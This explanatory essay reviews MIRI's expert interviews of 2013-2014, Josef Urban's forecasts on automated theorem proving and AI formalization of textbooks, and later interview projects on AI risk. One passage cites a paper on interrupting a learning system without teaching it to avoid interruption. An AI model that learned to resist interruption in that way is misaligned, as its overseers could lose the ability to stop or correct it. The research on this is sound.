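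He put dates on his forecasts. The table lists the main ones, including bets of up to €10,000 that he offered publicly in 2014, and a forecast from January 2023 in *Interview with Josef Urban* (Hosni, 2023).

| Made in | Forecast | Due by | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Provers find 80% of both Flyspeck and Mizar, on 2013 hardware | 2033 | 58.4% of Mizar by 2021, on newer hardware |
| 2013 | Computers translate most mathematics textbooks into formal language | 2033 | AI systems translated the main text of a topology textbook in 2026 |
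| 2014 | Provers find 60% of both libraries | 2024 | Nearly met for Mizar |
| 2014 | Automatic translation becomes usable, his "conservative" estimate | 2039 | Usable by January 2026 |
| 2023 | Computers translate large parts of mathematics | 2033 to 2043 | Well under way |

In *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023) measured progress on the 60% bet using the same version of Mizar that Urban's group used in 2013. Their best combination of methods, with seven minutes of processor time per theorem, raised the success rate from 40.6% to 58.4%. The researchers, who included Urban, called this part of the bet largely complete.

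They acknowledged that some of their methods used GPUs, while the bet assumed the 2014 setting. This probably made little difference, because methods guided by decision trees reached 55.6% on a development sample using ordinary processors. For the Flyspeck half, they pointed to a program that had proved 66% of a higher-order logic library by 2018, but that was a different library. If provers kept improving at the pace seen on Mizar from 2013 to 2021, they would reach 80% around 2031. The later theorems are likely to be harder, so the 2033 forecast could still prove right or wrong.

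Translating mathematics into formal language went much faster than Urban expected. For *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, Urban (2026) connected a commercial language model to a proof checker and told it to formalize a standard topology textbook. Whenever the model stopped, a script repeated the same short instruction, between 1,000 and 2,000 times in total. The model wrote about 130,000 lines in two weeks, for about $100 in subscription fees.

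The model did not always work sensibly. One theorem depends on ideas that the book defines only several chapters later. The model spent almost four hours writing out ever more terms of an infinite construction before it moved the missing material earlier, and the whole proof took about 20 hours. Early on, it also sometimes proved only a special case of a general theorem in the book. A proof checker accepts such a proof, so a person still has to compare the statements with the book, much as engineers have to check a specification.

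*Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) then covered all 39 of the book's sections on general topology, except the exercises. Urban was again one of the researchers. Over 24 working days, language models produced machine-checked proofs of 806 results, and no human wrote any of the code. The models first wrote each proof as an outline with placeholders, and automated provers of the kind Urban had described in 2013 filled many of the gaps.

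Other groups have gone beyond textbooks. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) describes how the company Math, Inc. formalized the strong prime number theorem. The company's system also completed formal proofs of the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, after human experts had set up and begun the project. The system turned 40 pages of research papers into 200,000 lines of code.

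Urban's 2013 forecast has not literally come true, since it was about most textbooks and this is only one. But the method is cheap and works in more than one proof system, and the deadline is still seven years away. In 2013 he listed what was missing: paired formal and informal texts to train on, a large library of background mathematics, and provers strong enough to fill gaps. The library and the provers helped in the second topology project. The paired texts mattered less than he had thought, because general language models learned to translate without a special collection of them.

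### Forecasting, and a problem of MIRI's own

Muehlhauser also interviewed people who studied prediction itself, including Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who talked to him about serious futurism. Hanson's approach is clearest in his later book *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he assumes that people learn to copy brains into software and uses standard economics and other established fields to work out what would follow. Specialists can therefore criticize each step, but the conclusions hold only if the starting assumption does. So far AI has advanced through trained neural networks instead, so the book's main scenario remains untested.

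Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked on the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament organized by a US intelligence research agency. The project showed that some people forecast world events better than others, and that practice, teamwork and good ways of combining estimates improve forecasts. Most of the tournament's questions had answers within about a year, so the results are much weaker evidence about twenty-year forecasts. Like the tournament's questions, each of Urban's bets specified a measure and a date, which makes it possible to say that he was nearly right about Mizar.

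The interview with the mathematician Nik Weaver, on paradoxes of rational agency, was about one of MIRI's own technical problems. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will itself act only when it has a proof that an action is safe. If both use the same formal system, the first AI needs to know that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem gets in the way. Writing □P for "the system proves P", the theorem says:

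If the system proves □P → P, then it already proves P.

A system can therefore prove that its own proof of a statement would be correct only if it can prove the statement itself. If it could do this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones. So the first AI can't approve a successor that reasons as it does simply by trusting the successor's proofs.

Weaver had proposed a way around this. He added to arithmetic a notion of what a rational agent may assert, with weaker rules than those for truth, so that a system could in a sense confirm its own soundness. MIRI's researchers could examine this proposal by checking the mathematics, whereas they would have to wait years to see whether the forecasts from the interviews with Esmaeilzadeh and Urban came true.

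### What the experts knew and what they predicted

Esmaeilzadeh and Urban both described the state of their fields accurately. Dennard scaling had ended for the reasons Esmaeilzadeh gave, and the two obstacles Urban described were real. Their forecasts were most accurate when they extended a trend they had measured themselves. Urban had seen the share of Mizar proofs that automated provers could find rise from 14% to 40%, and his guess of 60% by 2024 was close.

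The experts' forecasts were worse when the decisive change came from outside their own work. Urban told Muehlhauser that AI predictions "often take longer than expected", yet his own forecast for automatic translation was about thirteen years too late. Much larger industry teams had developed the kind of language model that made it possible sooner. He did little better in January 2023, when he still expected large-scale translation to take another decade or two and remarked that language models often did badly with unfamiliar terminology. Three years later he used one to write 130,000 lines in a little-known proof system.

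Esmaeilzadeh came closer to foreseeing the change in his field, since he named GPUs as a promising direction. But he gave numbers only for the chips the industry then relied on, and the growth that mattered for AI came from GPUs.

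## How the method was judged

Muehlhauser first assessed the interviews in February 2014, in MIRI's blog post reviewing its 2013 research. Each interview had taken a few hours of staff time, compared with 5 to 25 hours for a short analysis post and 10 to 60 for an in-depth one. He concluded that interviews were a "highly efficient" way to reach some of his goals, so he aimed to do more of them in 2014.

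If "a few hours" means three to five, the 16 interviews of 2013 took 48 to 80 hours in total, about as long as one of the longest in-depth posts. But MIRI chose the question for an analysis post, while an interview was limited to what the expert knew. Muehlhauser also counted only staff time. An expert who wrote careful answers to seven questions, as Klein did, may have spent longer on the interview than Muehlhauser, so MIRI probably saved some of the time by shifting work onto the experts.

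### Results against the five goals

Without measurements, Muehlhauser judged how well the year's research had met his five goals from his own impressions and a few conversations with people who followed MIRI's work closely. He wrote that strong tests of MIRI's assumptions that took little effort were hard to find, but that the Morrisett interview had weakly confirmed some of those assumptions. The Esmaeilzadeh interview had slightly changed Muehlhauser's views on Moore's law, and the Urban interview had slightly changed his views on automated reasoning. He couldn't tell how much the research had helped other researchers, and expected such effects to take several years. He also had no good measure of how well it explained MIRI's views, though readers often told him that a post had been clarifying. He gave a plain yes only for the goal about relationships.

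Muehlhauser had page-view counts for MIRI's 2013 research. The Aaronson and Esmaeilzadeh interviews had each drawn about 13,500 views, and only his own post "When Will AI Be Created?" had more, with about 15,500. Older pages had more time to collect views, and MIRI published all its interviews in the second half of the year, which makes the two figures more impressive. But none of the other 14 interviews made his list of the nine most viewed pieces, the last of which had about 3,500 views, so the two popular ones are weak evidence that a typical interview had many readers.

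### The price of a 2:1 update

Muehlhauser was much less hopeful about the biggest questions, such as when advanced AI will arrive and how fast it will then improve. He wrote that people might have to accept "10 PhD theses worth of work before we get a 2:1 Bayesian update" on a question like that. The 2:1 is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for using it is:

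new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance has odds of 1:1. Evidence with a ratio of 2:1 doubles them to 2:1, a probability of about 67%. If they start at 10%, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%.

If a thesis takes five years, Muehlhauser was imagining fifty years of work for that one step, or 100,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If interviews produced evidence at the same rate, a five-hour interview would move a 50% belief by about a thousandth of a percentage point. He surely didn't mean the remark that literally. Interviews were efficient for meeting people and learning smaller facts, but his remark shows that he can't have been calling them efficient for settling the big questions.

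Muehlhauser also thought it was good to "marinate" in relevant fields by reading and asking questions, even without knowing which beliefs would change, because the facts would probably improve his intuitions. That may be true but is very hard to check, since nobody can compare his later judgments with the ones he would have made without the interviews.

### The reversal

In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan*, published in June 2014, Muehlhauser said MIRI would finish a few pending strategic research projects and then do less of that work, leaving most of it to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The plan did not mention interviews. In his March 2015 review of the previous year, he said MIRI had decided midway through 2014 to de-prioritize interviews "due to apparent diminishing returns".

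Muehlhauser had started nearly all of the 54 interviews of 2014 by early that year, before he changed his mind about the method, so they mostly reflect his earlier view of it.

MIRI published no measurements to support either its old verdict or its new one. In February 2014 Muehlhauser suggested surveying some of the people MIRI hoped to influence about how its research had affected them, but the March 2015 review contains no results from such a survey. He kept that review short, partly because the five-part review of 2013 had taken "more effort to produce than it was worth".

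Interviews about verification, the subject Muehlhauser had covered most, probably did become less useful. By spring 2014 he had spoken to so many people about it that another was likely to repeat some of what he had heard. But the June plan suggests a different and better-documented reason for cutting interviews, which is that MIRI had found more valuable things to do with the time. It had heard that AI researchers were starting to take the problem seriously and to ask what the technical research agenda was and what their students could do about it. MIRI wanted to write that agenda and recruit people to work on it. Muehlhauser later reported that recruitment had fallen short of his goals in 2014, mostly because he had too few staff to start new efforts. With more valuable work to do and too few people to do it, it made sense to cut interviews even if they were still as useful as before.

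### How good the interviews were as evidence

Muehlhauser picked the experts himself, and neither annual review gives the number who declined. Some were already close to MIRI. Two of the 16 people he interviewed in 2013, Roman Yampolskiy and Benja Fallenstein, had co-written papers that MIRI listed as part of its own research for the year.

Muehlhauser also tended to state his own view in his questions. His main example of a confirmed assumption was Morrisett's reply that he completely agreed with a MIRI blog post arguing that mathematical proofs improve security and safety but don't guarantee them. Most specialists in secure software would probably accept that, whether or not MIRI was right about AI. Suppose the chance that Morrisett would agree was 90% if MIRI's wider view of AI safety was correct and 75% if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 90/75 = 1.2, so his agreement would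 raise a 50% belief in MIRI's wider view to about 55%. These figures are only illustrative, but they fit Muehlhauser's description of the result as weak.

Muehlhauser reused a few questions but had no common list for the series. He did not ask all seventy interviewees whether safety has to come first, so nobody can say what share of them thought so. MIRI apparently never published a synthesis. *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* drew on several interviews, but a reader who wanted to know what the experts as a group had taught MIRI would have had to read every interview.

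Alexander Kruel, who used the name XiXiDu on the forum LessWrong, had already tried asking AI researchers a standard list of questions about risk, starting in 2011. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* records that he asked by what year they would give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 experts, and the median answers from those who gave full numbers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Most of those who answered seemed to find it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction, which went against MIRI's views. Muehlhauser's method could hardly have produced this result, because he did not ask a large group the same question about extinction. But he learned things about kernels and transistors that he would have missed with a standard list.

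These weaknesses did the most harm to the goal of testing assumptions and matter less for learning facts. Esmaeilzadeh's explanation of why chips have dark silicon doesn't become less sound because Muehlhauser chose to interview him, and people can check it without a random sample of chip designers.

### The request for an independent review

Outside assessments of the series are scarce. The closest thing to one is a 2013 LessWrong discussion of whether MIRI should ask independent experts about its basic claims. *Follow up to Why I'm Skeptical About Unproven Causes* argued that donors who are very uncertain about what works should fund efforts to find out. When a reader asked for the cheapest way to become more certain about MIRI, the post's author suggested more external review by experts, and mentioned the interviews by Muehlhauser and Kruel as a partial exception to the lack of such review.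 The author may have meant Muehlhauser's 2012 interviews on AGI, since the MIRI series was new.

Muehlhauser agreed that a review would be good, but wanted experts who had shown they could change their minds and would work through the arguments. The post's author replied that this sounded as if MIRI would blame the choice of experts whenever it disliked the result.

In his answer, Muehlhauser said that MIRI wanted to know if its assumptions were right and could judge a criticism by its content, while outsiders wanted to know if MIRI was worth supporting and often had to go by the critic's credentials. His example was Russ Roberts, an economist and podcast host, who had apparently become less worried about AI after hearing an argument from the writer Kevin Kelly that Muehlhauser considered irrelevant.

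His other example was Paul Christiano, a critic who had changed MIRI's mind. In mid-2012 Christiano, who had just finished an undergraduate degree, criticized Yudkowsky's case for a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more capable in a short time. Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with MIRI, helped him. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had regarded the speed of takeoff as a "moderately closed question". The critique led them to consider it open, so Yudkowsky wrote a long paper about it. MIRI reported no change of mind that large from any of the interviews. But Christiano needed several conversations, with calculations on whiteboards, and had to know MIRI's argument well. His critique also left only scattered notes, so outsiders could not check it.

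Muehlhauser then imagined ten of the world's top AI experts spending two weeks on MIRI's arguments. He thought MIRI should become more confident if their main objections were philosophical ones such as the Chinese room, a thought experiment meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding. One reader replied that a group like that would have to be very unrepresentative. Another pointed out that "top 10 AI experts" meant the people MIRI thought were the top ten.

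The critics had the stronger argument. If MIRI chooses the reviewers and decides which of their reasons count, it can explain away almost any result. It could have reduced this problem by letting someone else pick the reviewers, or by saying in advance what answers would count against it. Muehlhauser was still right that MIRI would have learned little from a list of famous doubters without their reasons. He mentioned that Peter Norvig, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was fairly confident that AI was hundreds of years away, and that they had not had time to work out why they disagreed. A written interview would have been a good way to find out.

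The October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy came closer to what the post's author wanted. Karnofsky called the meeting and, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, opened it by explaining that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often agreed that something MIRI was doing was a bad strategy. MIRI had less control over who asked questions and what they asked, but it still published the transcript.

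### Relationships that followed

Muehlhauser was sure the interviews had met only one of their goals, which was to form new relationships. The best-documented case is Nik Weaver, the mathematician who worked on Löb's theorem. MIRI published his interview in February 2014 and later listed him among the researchers who visited Berkeley that year to work on its problems for a few days or weeks. The interview may have helped to arrange the visit. It can't have started his interest in those problems, because the first question in *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (Muehlhauser 2014) is about a paper he had written on them in 2013.

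Fallenstein was interviewed in 2013 and joined MIRI as a research fellow in April 2014. Fallenstein was already writing papers for MIRI at the time of the interview, so the relationship clearly came first. In its June 2014 plan, MIRI said its research workshops had let it recruit both of that year's new researchers.

Laurent Orseau talked to Muehlhauser about AGI in 2013. Three years later he and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper on how people can interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions. But Orseau is also listed as an interviewee in Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI*, and had probably answered Kruel's questions before Muehlhauser approached him. In all three cases the expert was interested before the interview, so it is hard to say how much the interview added. Most of the specialists in verification and hardware,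 whom MIRI would have been less likely to meet without the interviews, have no public record of later work with MIRI.

### Later interview projects

Vael Gates fixed several of these weaknesses. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates drew 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, so the sample did not depend on whom Gates knew. Every interview covered the same core subjects, including the argument that very intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. Gates's team labeled the common answers in the transcripts and counted them. About 75% of the researchers said at some point that people would eventually build something like AGI, but they were fairly evenly split on the argument about designers' intentions.

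Gates also measured the effect of the interviews, as Muehlhauser had wanted to do for MIRI's research. Five or six months later, 51% of participants reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work as a result. The method was time-consuming, with 65 to 97 hours of conversation before anyone labeled a transcript, and Gates learned little about each researcher's own specialty. Because Gates presented arguments for AI risk during the conversations, the answers don't reliably show what people had thought beforehand.

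The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. This gives some support to Muehlhauser's habit of starting from an expert's own papers. The survey also criticizes earlier surveys for not examining the beliefs behind skepticism about AI safety or respondents' familiarity with the field. A questionnaire that covers both can help separate informed disagreement from unfamiliarity, which Muehlhauser's interviews did not do systematically. But it can't follow up a surprising answer, as he did when he pressed Pierce on the value of verification.

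In *Big Picture AI Safety*, written for the research nonprofit FAR AI, McLean (2024) reported on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. McLean had a standard list of questions, such as what the first human-level AI would look like and what mistakes the AI safety community had made, and wrote up the answers by theme. Seven interviewees thought that human-level AI would be broadly similar to the large language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. The report supplied the synthesis that MIRI's series lacked, but its counts need to be read with care because the questions changed gradually, not every interview covered every topic, and McLean inferred some of the predictions from the overall tone of the conversation.

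Selection remained a problem. McLean looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for people who were easy to reach, and all the interviewees took the risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Several criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to respond. McLean also avoided technical detail to concentrate on the overall picture, so the interviews could not have produced anything like Klein's account of how to prove a kernel correct.

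In its own interviews, AI Impacts used only four core questions and spent most of the time on what evidence for existential risk from AI the researcher found most convincing. This makes the researchers' reasoning easier to compare. AI Impacts published a summary only if the researcher gave permission, and some had not yet done so when it posted the list. If those who withhold permission differ from the rest, the published summaries will be misleading as a set.

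After he left MIRI, Muehlhauser went on to interview experts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he started from a single question, whether there was computer security research that seemed unimportant in the near term but would matter for advanced AI and might take decades. The two pages of notes are organized under a few headings and end with a list of people to talk to next. They are quicker to use than a MIRI interview, and the stated question makes clear why the conversation took place. But readers get less of the expert's own wording and have to trust the note-taker's summary.

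The organization once published notes from almost every conversation it had with an expert, but later became more selective. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why it was sharing less in general. The organization's thinking had become harder to explain, and two blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours. Few useful criticisms came from the general public, so the staff relied mostly on people who knew each subject well. In controversial areas, publishing could also help opponents or damage the organization's reputation. It would still post notes that seemed interesting or helpful if the interviewee was comfortable, but its program officers usually kept conversations with close contacts private.

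This probably makes it easier for experts to speak frankly, but outsiders can no longer check what they said or learn from it. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*, published when the organization changed its name in November 2025, explained the reduced transparency more simply, saying that its early level of transparency "didn't scale well" as it grew.
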